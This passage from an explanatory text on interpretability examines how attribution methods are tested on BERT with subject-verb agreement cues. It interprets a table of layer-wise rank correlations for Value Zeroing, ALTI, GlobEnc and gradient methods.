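Tests with known cues leave the text intact, but they assume that the model relied on the grammatically correct cue. High accuracy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it for any one sentence. In the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, 67% of the correct verbs are plural, so a model with a mild preference for plurals would often be right without using the subject. Determiners can also be enough to choose the verb, as "these" is in "these books on the shelf". If the model relied on "these", a faithful method would give that word a high score, and the test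 would count this as an error.

The sentences are also short, and each has one main cue. A method that finds the subject among nine tokens may not be the best at finding the evidence in a long document.

### Single layers and whole models

Some of the disagreement disappears once one separates what a layer does from what the final prediction depends on. The Value Zeroing study contains a good example. It trained classifiers to tell from the hidden word's vector whether the missing word should be singular or plural, and checked whether they did better in the layers where each method gave the cue more weight. These are the rank correlations across the layers of BERT:

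| Method | BERT as released | BERT after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Vector lengths, whole attention block | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GlobEnc, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

A gradient at a given layer measures how much the prediction still depends on the cue's own vector from that layer on. Once attention has copied the cue's information to the hidden position, the prediction no longer depends on the original vector, so the gradient score should fall as the classifiers improve. A working gradient method should therefore give a negative correlation, so the strongly negative values don't support the study's conclusion that gradient methods are unreliable for single layers.

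The classifiers are an imperfect reference for the other methods too. They measure everything that has reached the hidden position, while a single-layer score measures only what that layer adds, so a late layer could hold the answer clearly while taking nothing more from the cue. With only 12 layers to compare, the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance.
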